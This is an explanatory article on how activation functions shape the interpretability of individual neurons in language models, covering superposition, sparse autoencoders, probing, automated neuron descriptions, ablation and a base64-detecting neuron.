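# Specialised neurons in language models and how the activation function affects their interpretability

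## Neurons, activation functions and the problem of mixed meanings

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks attention layers and feed-forward layers. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable kind of content, such as French text or Python code, while others respond to a mixture of content with no obvious connection. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes by looking inside it, would be much easier if every neuron were of the first kind. The activation function, one small part of the design, affects how many are.

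### What a neuron does

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) work on each position separately. In the models that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

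If we leave out some constant offsets and a rescaling of the input, a feed-forward layer computes

W_out · φ(W_in · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer list of numbers, the activation function φ changes each of those numbers on its own, and the matrix W_out turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Written like this, the layer looks like a single block. But it is really a sum of separate parts. Call the first row of W_in w₁ and the first column of W_out v₁, and so on for the others:

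W_out · φ(W_in · x) = φ(w₁ · x) v₁ + φ(w₂ · x) v₂ + … + φ(wₙ · x) vₙ

Each term is one neuron. The product wᵢ · x, called the pre-activation, measures how well the residual stream matches the neuron's input weights. The function φ turns the pre-activation into the activation, which scales the neuron's output vector vᵢ before it is added to the residual stream. Both wᵢ and vᵢ are fixed after training, so only the amount of vᵢ that the neuron adds varies from token to token. Suppose a neuron's input weights match French text and its output vector raises the logits of French words. The neuron then makes a French continuation more likely on French text and has almost no effect on other text. People who hope to interpret a model neuron by neuron have this kind of neuron in mind.

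### ReLU and GELU

The simplest activation function in common use is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many language models have instead used the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution is at most x.

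| Pre-activation | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 | 1.95 |

ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. GELU multiplies the input by a fraction that grows smoothly, from about 2% at −2 to 31% at −0.5 and 98% at 2. The two functions nearly agree for large inputs of either sign, and "the neuron fires" means much the same thing for both, a clearly positive activation. They differ just below zero, where GELU dips to about −0.17 near an input of −0.75 and then climbs back towards zero. A GELU neuron with a mildly negative pre-activation therefore subtracts a little of its output vector, while a ReLU neuron adds nothing.

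Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended GELU because it made networks more accurate, and interpretability played no part in their choice. The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, the median error was 7.89% with GELU and 8.16% with ReLU.

### Why the activation function makes neurons special

It is not obvious that a single neuron should mean anything, and the reason it might is the activation function φ. Without φ, the layer is W_out · W_in · x. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_in with M · W_in and W_out with W_out · M⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. But this replacement can change every hidden value. What the first hidden unit responds to would then depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent ways of writing the layer, so there would be no point in studying it.

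With φ between them, a rotation and its inverse no longer cancel. Take two neurons with pre-activations (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Neurons can still be reordered without changing the result, but they can't be mixed together this way. The activation function therefore singles out one set of axes, with one axis per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and contrasts it with the residual stream, where on this argument no axis is special.

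A privileged basis encourages the things a model represents to align with neurons, but does not guarantee it, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The activation function acts on each pre-activation separately, so a layer that has to respond sharply to one property benefits from a neuron that carries only that property. Some direct evidence for this incentive comes from a test introduced in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), which uses a purpose-built activation function whose special axes the experimenter can rotate. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), summarises the result as a tendency for representations to align with those axes, wherever they point.

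The idea that no axis is special is a good first approximation for the residual stream, the vectors that pass between layers, but it is probably not exactly true. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied these vectors in 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model with the most similar axis of another, then repeated the exercise after a random rotation. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs. One suspected cause is that popular optimisers such as Adam adjust the numbers coordinate by coordinate during training.

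### One meaning or several

Researchers usually call a thing that a model represents a "feature", but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the term. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, because "a cat or a car" would then qualify as easily as "a cat". Counting only properties that people understand seems too narrow, since a network may well represent something we have no name for. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

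A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The distinction depends partly on what the observer counts as a single meaning, a difficulty that Gurnee and colleagues also point out.

The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a shape common to all three, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it makes the neuron fire strongly. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared element that would explain all of them.

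Language models have neurons like this too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

Such neurons are hard to label neatly, and they also make it harder for interpretability researchers to understand how neurons in one layer influence neurons in the next. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, as Olah and colleagues point out, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

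### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Olah and colleagues introduced the term after finding that one layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that cleanly detected cars, from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, while the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because the network had already isolated cars in the earlier layer, the mixing looks more like a way to use fewer neurons than a failure to separate cars from dogs. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

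*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) includes a drawing that shows how two neurons can store the three features red, green and blue. Each axis is one neuron's activation, which can be negative or positive. Each feature is an arrow of length one from the centre, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows. Red points to (1, 0), green to about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue to about (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes with all three colours and the second neuron's with green and blue, so both are polysemantic.

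The reading for a colour is how far the stored point lies along that colour's arrow. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. The two negative readings are interference, which arises because the arrows aren't at right angles, and a ReLU sets them to zero. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5 and blue reads −1, so the ReLU leaves only red and green, at half strength. If all three are present at full strength, the arrows cancel and the point sits at the centre, as it would with no colour present. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at once.

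Language plausibly meets that condition, since any given sentence involves very few of the features a model might represent. Geometry also helps, because although a space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore in principle hold far more features than neurons, each interfering only slightly with the rest.

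Small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

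*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) analyses the trade-off by measuring how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. In the colour drawing, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, and the three shares add up to the two available neurons. In the paper's toy model, the features that matter most for performance tend to get a full dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. If large models work similarly, we should expect a minority of clean neurons, for the most useful features, and many mixed ones.

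This evidence does not establish that superposition is the cause of polysemantic neurons in large language models, because the toy networks are tiny and their features artificial. Polysemanticity can also have other causes. For example, a model could give its features completely separate directions that are rotated away from the neurons, a possibility that Scherlis and colleagues mention and set aside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature. The cause matters in practice because a better choice of axes would reveal all the features if they are merely rotated, but no choice of axes could do so if they are in superposition, since there are then more features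 than axes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted superposition looked for units other than neurons, mainly using the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations. It turns each vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up one learned direction for each number that isn't zero. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list, which keeps few of them active at once. If superposition is right, each learned direction should pick up one of the features that the neurons share. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, concentrated on a version with 4,096 learned features, and found these much easier to interpret than the neurons. They had first tried to train models without superposition and concluded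 that this would not produce clean neurons, which helps explain why they changed approach. According to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the learned features in a poorly tuned autoencoder can be dead, meaning that they almost never activate. Others have challenged the premise that neurons are a poor unit, notably Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

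### Two questions about neurons

Sparse autoencoders are used to find more interpretable units in a model that has already been trained. Working with the neurons themselves raises two questions. The first is which neurons are specialised, and what would count as good evidence that they are. The second is whether a different activation function could produce more specialised neurons, since the activation function is the reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation function designed for this purpose, the softmax linear unit.

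## How researchers find a neuron that responds to one kind of content

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and larger models have more. To find specialised ones, researchers can start from a neuron and look for what it responds to, or start from a property of text, such as being in French, and search for a neuron that tracks it. Both methods produce a guess about what the neuron does. Such guesses are usually easy to make but hard to check, and each method can make a wrong guess look right for different reasons.

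### Top-activating examples

The simplest method is to run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and collect the passages where it is highest, usually ten or twenty. A person then reads these passages, with the activating tokens highlighted, and guesses what they have in common. This requires no training and no prior idea of what the neuron might do, so public websites can offer such lists for entire models. One such site, Neuronpedia, covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models by November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

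A clear theme among the sentences that activate a neuron most can still mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined one unit of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest activations were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text they described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940, and in a collection of novels they described people pulling things out of coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label for the unit, a problem the researchers called an "interpretability illusion".

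They trace it partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow slice of language, so its top sentences rank highest only within that slice. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A control experiment supports this. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single units, 82% of the lists for random directions, and 14% of random sets of ten sentences. Finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit is special.

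The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output rather than feed-forward neurons, so there was less reason to expect them to be meaningful. But feed-forward neurons can mislead in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues describe an early-layer neuron in the smallest model of Pythia, a family of open language models, that fires on many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have missed nearly everything else the neuron does.

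Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a neuron's label on several datasets. Using one mixed dataset gives some of the same protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relied on this by drawing its examples from The Pile, which combines text from many sources. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

A list of top examples also leaves out near misses, which are similar passages that don't activate the unit. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Its top examples would all contain "stop", so a reader could conclude that it detects the word alone. Only passages where "stop" appears in other contexts and the unit does not activate would correct this mistake.

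The list also omits weak activations. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the model behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations well below a neuron's maximum. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. One check that takes little compute is to calculate the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to detect the names of athletes in particular sports, most turned out to respond to words about the sport in general, and the apparent hockey neuron looked more like a Canada neuron.

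### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from the property. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is in there somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to at most k neurons, which forces it to find the ones that matter most. The procedure has four steps:

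1. Collect text and label it for the property, for example French or not French.
2. Run the model on the text and record the activations of every neuron in a layer.
3. Choose k neurons and fit a classifier that uses only those.
4. Measure how well the classifier does on text that played no part in the first three steps.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first discard neurons whose average activation hardly differs between texts with and without the property. For small sets, they can then search for the provably best one. For larger sets, they fit a classifier to many neurons, drop those with the smallest weights and repeat.

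At k = 1, the classifier applies a threshold to one neuron's activation. If the classifier performs well, that neuron alone separates the labelled examples. To illustrate the score, suppose the test set has 1,000 passages, 200 of them in French, and that the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold on 104 passages, 100 of them in French.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 100 / 104, or 96%.
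- Recall is the share of French passages on which the neuron fires: 100 / 200, or 50%.
- The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.66.

This neuron rarely fires on anything but French, yet it misses half of the French passages. It may respond to something narrower, such as French legal prose, and researchers can look for clues in the 100 passages it missed. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron of this kind when they probed for verbs. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. High recall with low precision is harder to interpret because the neuron may respond either to something broader than the label or to several unrelated things.

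The neuron's 96% precision depends on how much of the text is in French. It fired on 4 of the 800 passages that weren't in French, or 0.5%. In a million passages of which only 1% were in French, the same neuron would fire at the same rates on 5,000 French passages and 4,950 others, so its precision would be about 50%. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they probed for the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its raw activations, and the rest were section titles.

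The choice of negative examples affects how precisely researchers can identify what a neuron responds to. If they train a probe to tell politicians' names only from random words, it may pick out a neuron for people in general. If they use only the names of other people as negative examples, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political. Averaging activations over a whole passage is convenient for properties such as language, but it also hides differences between neurons. For example, a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs would both have high averages on French text.

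When a probe scores poorly at k = 1 but well at k = 3, the property may be in superposition, spread over several neurons that each have other meanings. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the property may instead combine simpler ones, each with its own neuron. For example, a model could represent living female footballers with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. The one-neuron probe would then fail even though each neuron had a single meaning.

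Probing cannot rule out that a neuron also responds to something rare. If a French neuron also fires on a string that appears once in ten million tokens, random samples will almost never contain that string. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the neuron's top-activating examples in text that should contain little French. Their own French neuron fires on French names within text in other languages. This seems a natural extension of responding to French, but it shows how hard it is to say exactly what the neuron responds to.

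### Reading the weights

Some information about a neuron is available without running the model on a large corpus. Multiplying its output vector v by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to compute logits, gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. If u is the row of the matrix for a particular token and a is the neuron's activation, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit is, apart from a final rescaling,

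a × (u · v)

Suppose u · v is 0.2 for the French word "maison" and the activation is 3. The neuron adds 0.6 to the word's logit, which makes "maison" about 1.8 times as likely relative to a word the neuron doesn't affect. Sorting the vocabulary by u · v shows which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses most.

Gurnee and colleagues used this projection on neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lower-case ones, as expected if they help the model start a new sentence. The lower-case exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the same neurons also help to write web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence. Inspecting only the inputs would probably not have revealed this.

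The projection shows only the neuron's direct effect on the prediction. Later layers also receive its output vector and may use it, and for a neuron near the start of the model this indirect effect can matter more. A projection that looks like noise is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has no clear role.

Reading the input side is harder, because what reaches a neuron depends on how the attention layers have mixed the surrounding tokens. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way to do it for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention head, one of the parallel units of an attention layer, takes a weighted average over the tokens up to the current one. Each token's weight is its score divided by the total of all the scores, which normally varies between texts. Some heads, however, spread their attention widely and largely regardless of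 which tokens they are averaging. The totals for these heads stay fairly stable because they are sums of many similar terms, so Gibson estimated them once, from a single "calibration text", and treated them as constants.

Six such heads then contribute approximately

p₁ · c(x₁) + p₂ · c(x₂) + … + pₙ · c(xₙ)

to the neuron's pre-activation. Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text so far, each p depends only on position, and c(x) is a number that the weights fix for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking the vocabulary by c(x) reveals which surrounding words push the neuron up or down. For neuron 704, the words at the top include "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Labour", and those at the bottom include "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas". It apparently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The calibration text need not contain anything that activates the neuron, which is an advantage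 over top-activating examples.

The method uses several approximations. Gibson analysed what the neurons receive when the current token is "the", and the totals for some heads shift on computer code, which has an unusual density of common words. The method also relies on first-layer heads taking the tokens themselves as input. Deeper heads take vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so extending the method to them would require more than repeating the calculation.

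### Automated descriptions

Reading lists of examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons is impractical, so researchers have used language models to do it. The best-known early attempt is *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with the activation of each token, and wrote a short explanation of what activated it. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 if the explanation is no help in predicting them.

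Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI described most of those as not very interesting. Possible causes of a low score include a neuron with many meanings, a poor explanation, and a poor prediction from a good explanation. Poor explanations accounted for part of the problem, since scores rose when GPT-4 revised the explanations using counterexamples. The neurons themselves may also have been hard to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that the OpenAI researchers also searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain. These directions averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons, although the search had optimised them for that score. OpenAI also obtained higher scores by training models with different activation functions.

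A high score is not fully reliable either. EleutherAI notes that this kind of scoring favours explanations that are too broad, and illustrates this with the word "stop". Suppose a unit has activation 1 on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and 0 everywhere else, but the explanation is just "the word stop". A sample of 1,000 tokens of mostly top-activating text might contain "stop" ten times, eight of them after "don't" or "won't". Predicting 1 for all ten gives a correlation of 0.89. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, "stop" might appear 100 times, still with only eight after "don't" or "won't", and the correlation drops to 0.28. The explanation is equally wrong in both cases, but the first text contains too few other uses of "stop" to reveal the error.

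In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly by checking whether each neuron fires on all the texts that mention the stated concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, later improved both halves of the process. They described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, treating positive and negative activations separately. They trained one model to write descriptions and another to predict activations from them. For each neuron and sign, the first model wrote 25 candidates and the second picked the best. This selection matters a great deal because candidates can vary widely in quality. For one neuron, five descriptions written from its top examples scored between 0.01 and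 0.86, and only the highest-scoring one mentioned that the neuron responded to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB". On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert.

The comparison with the expert is informative, but the 0.61 means little on its own. When Choi and colleagues made the predictions with a larger model that was not specially trained for the task, the same comparison came out at 0.38 to 0.34. The ranking stayed the same, but the scores fell by more than a third. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a high score can reflect the skill of the predicting model as much as the quality of the description. The gap between OpenAI's scores and Transluce's therefore does not show a difference between the neurons of GPT-2 and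 those of Llama. The scoring passages were also mostly top-activating ones, 20 for every 5 random ones, so the scores cover weak activations and near misses poorly.

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes each neuron's behaviour with explicit rules instead of a predicting model. Its program takes a top-activating passage and keeps only as much text before the token on which the neuron fires as it needs to preserve half of the activation. It blanks out the remaining tokens one at a time to find the important ones, then replaces those with plausible substitutes and keeps any version that still activates the neuron strongly. It merges the results into a graph of the tokens on which the neuron fires and the earlier tokens it requires. In one case the required tokens included "category: reptiles" and, later in the text, "idae", the ending of names such as Gekkonidae. When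 a neuron has unrelated meanings, its graph often splits into separate pieces, which makes mixed neurons easy to spot.

Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on a six-layer model that uses the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which they chose because its neurons more often have a single meaning. They built each neuron's graph from ten of its top 20 passages and tested it on the other ten. The average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Early neurons tend to respond to specific words, so rules about particular tokens suit them better than later neurons, which respond to subjects that many different words can signal. The results would probably be worse on a model with an ordinary activation function.

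More recent systems try to supply the missing negative examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a description of a unit, writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the real activations and revises the description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied the system mainly to the learned features of sparse autoencoders, but also to neurons. In one case, the first description was about technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that the unit responded to informal French.

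Their headline figures are less convincing than this example. A revised description beat the original for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. But each original competed with up to four revisions, and a random ranking of five descriptions would put a revision first 80% of the time.

Testing descriptions like this is also expensive. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post about a similar system, reports a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, compared with about $0.05 per neuron for Choi and colleagues. For a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, it probably makes sense to describe all of them cheaply and carefully test only those that matter. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the assumption that one description is enough. One of its agents splits a description into several independent conditions.

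### Ablation and steering

A neuron can respond reliably to French without the model using that response, so researchers test whether the model uses it by ablating the neuron. They set its activation to zero, or to its average, run the model again and measure how much the predictions change. The test needs at least two kinds of text, because a neuron that matters for French should matter much less elsewhere. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, the prediction error on French text rose by 8%, while other text was nearly unaffected. Ablation also removes the neuron's weak activations, so the measurement includes their effect, which a list of top examples would miss.

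A small effect from removing a neuron is difficult to interpret. In the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, removing a single one raised the error on French by only 0.2%. The neuron may be unimportant in that model, or other neurons may do the same job. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons with very similar behaviour in their six-layer model, and removing one member of such a pair could easily leave the predictions unchanged. A large effect can also mislead. If a neuron's activation is usually near 0.5, setting it to zero removes a constant contribution that later layers depend on, and the resulting damage may be unrelated to the neuron's speciality. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem.

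Ablation can also be used to search for neurons. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) averages the model's internal vectors over many examples of a concept, such as hateful comments, and feeds the average back in as an input. It then switches off each neuron in turn and ranks the neurons by how much the probabilities of a list of related words change. Because the examples are averaged first, each neuron takes one run instead of one run per example. However, the basic score doesn't check whether unrelated words change just as much, so a neuron that affects words in general could rank highly. The calculation also goes straight from the neuron's layer to the logits, so, like vocabulary projection, it leaves out anything the neuron does through later layers.

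Researchers can also test a description causally by replacing the neuron's activations with the ones that the description predicts. If the model's output stays the same, the description has captured what matters about the neuron. Bills and colleagues defined a score for this test, which is 1 when the replacement leaves the output unchanged and 0 when it does no better than using the neuron's average activation. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation score because the causal one took too much computation. Huang and colleagues ran causal tests on the same set of explanations and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts that the explanations named.

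In steering, the opposite of ablation, researchers raise a neuron's activation and see what the model then writes or predicts. This can show what the neuron is able to do, but not necessarily what it normally does, because a very high activation may never occur on real text. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, tried steering individual neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It selected them by estimating each neuron's effect as the change in its activation multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This estimate worked well for choosing candidates but exaggerated the effect of large changes. Many of the neurons were easier to describe by their role, such as suppressing generic words, than by a topic. A description of the text that activates such a neuron would leave out its role, which is the most useful thing to know about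 it, so *ADAG* (2026) has its describing model write two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate a neuron and one of the continuations that it promotes or suppresses.

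## The neuron that fires on base64 text

Base64 is a way of writing any computer file with 64 common characters: the upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, + and /. Because 64 is 2⁶, each character stands for six bits. Files consist of eight-bit bytes, so three bytes (24 bits) become four characters. The word "Cat", for example, becomes "Q2F0". Email programs use base64 to send attachments as text, and it also appears in web addresses, so text collected from the web contains a good deal of it.

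If the original file is compressed, as most images are, its base64 version is close to random, and no model can do much better than guess which of the 64 characters comes next. But a model can still predict what kind of token comes next, because base64 strings break up into short fragments, such as "Qg" and "zA", that are rare in English. A model that failed to detect base64 would give most of the probability to ordinary words and do badly on almost every token of the string.

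### A neuron whose whole effect is readable

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64 text. They found it in a one-layer transformer that uses the SoLU activation function, which lets the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others.

In most models, multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix misses the neuron's effects through later layers. A one-layer model has no later layers, so the result describes everything the neuron does, apart from the effects of LayerNorm. LayerNorm rescales the whole vector to a standard size, so how much the neuron changes the logits depends partly on what else is active. It hardly affects which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers.

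The base64 neuron makes mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words more likely as the next token, and common English words less likely. Because the neuron fires on base64 text, this amounts to a simple rule of predicting more base64 after base64.

A made-up example shows how much such a neuron can change the model's prediction. Suppose that, in the middle of a base64 string, the rest of the model assigns mixed-case fragments a combined probability of 1%. If the neuron adds 5 to the logit of each fragment and leaves the other logits unchanged, the fragments' combined probability rises to about 60%.

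- The odds of a fragment start at 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101.
- Adding 5 to the logits multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which brings them to 1.5.
- Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

Each fragment is now about 60 times as likely as before. The training loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. When a fragment comes next, the neuron lowers the loss by ln 60, or about 4.1 nats. When something else comes next, the neuron raises the loss by about 0.9 nats, because the probability left for all other tokens has fallen from 99% to 40%. The neuron lowers the loss overall only if fragments make up more than about 18% of the tokens that follow its firings. Fragments easily exceed that share inside a base64 string but are very unlikely to in ordinary prose, so the neuron is useful only if it fires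 selectively.

### Gaps in the evidence

Elhage and colleagues support their description with passages on which the neuron fires and with its output weights. The agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone, since nobody used the output weights to choose the passages. Still, "precisely" is a strong word for this evidence, because Elhage and colleagues show no similar-looking text, such as serial numbers, random passwords or the identifiers in video links, and no base64 strings on which the neuron stays inactive. Hexadecimal, which writes data with only the digits and the letters A to F, would be another natural test. Bricken and colleagues provide some reassurance on this point by mentioning that the same investigation of one-layer SoLU models also found a separate hexadecimal neuron.

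Elhage and colleagues also report no ablation of the neuron. Output weights do not fully substitute for an ablation, even in a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues point out that the weights could be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations, or that a unit might fire only where other parts of the model have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. An ablation on base64 and on other text, like the one Gurnee and colleagues ran on their French neurons, would have addressed both possibilities.

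The neuron is also a single, selected example from one small model. Elhage and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and say they would not defend most of their theories about particular neurons with much confidence. The clear interpretation of its output doesn't carry over to deep models, where researchers need other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret output vectors with a method they call the J-lens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

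### The same content without a dedicated neuron

A year later, Bricken and colleagues looked for base64 in a one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons and found no neuron devoted to it. Instead, they found it among the features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the neurons' activations. They used autoencoders of several sizes, each of which learns a "dictionary" of features. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, contained one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The next, with 4,096, contained three that between them covered the same text:

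- One fires mainly on letters.
- One fires mainly on digits.
- One fires on base64 that encodes plain text, as opposed to images or other data.

The digit feature raises the probability of much the same fragments as the letter feature, but it boosts digits far less. This makes sense because the tokeniser joins adjacent digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes "Bq", "89", "mp" and never "Bq", "8", "9", "mp". The token after a single-digit token therefore cannot begin with a digit.

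The third feature was harder to work out. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the top-activating examples of all three features, and only those of the third contained stretches of readable text.

A model can predict base64 better if it distinguishes strings that encode text from strings that encode other data. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, the first of every eight bits is always zero, so three of the four base64 characters in each group have only 32 possible values instead of 64. This makes base64 that encodes text more predictable than base64 that encodes an image, even without the regularities of English. Whether the model uses this limit on character values is unknown.

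Bricken and colleagues tested the letter feature more thoroughly than anyone had tested the SoLU neuron. They wrote a formula that scores how much more likely a string is in random base64 than in ordinary text. Each character in random base64 has a probability of 1/64, so any particular four-character string has a probability of about 1 in 17 million. The word "that" consists entirely of base64 characters, but it gets a low score because it is far more common than that in ordinary text. A string like "zQ9f" gets a high score.

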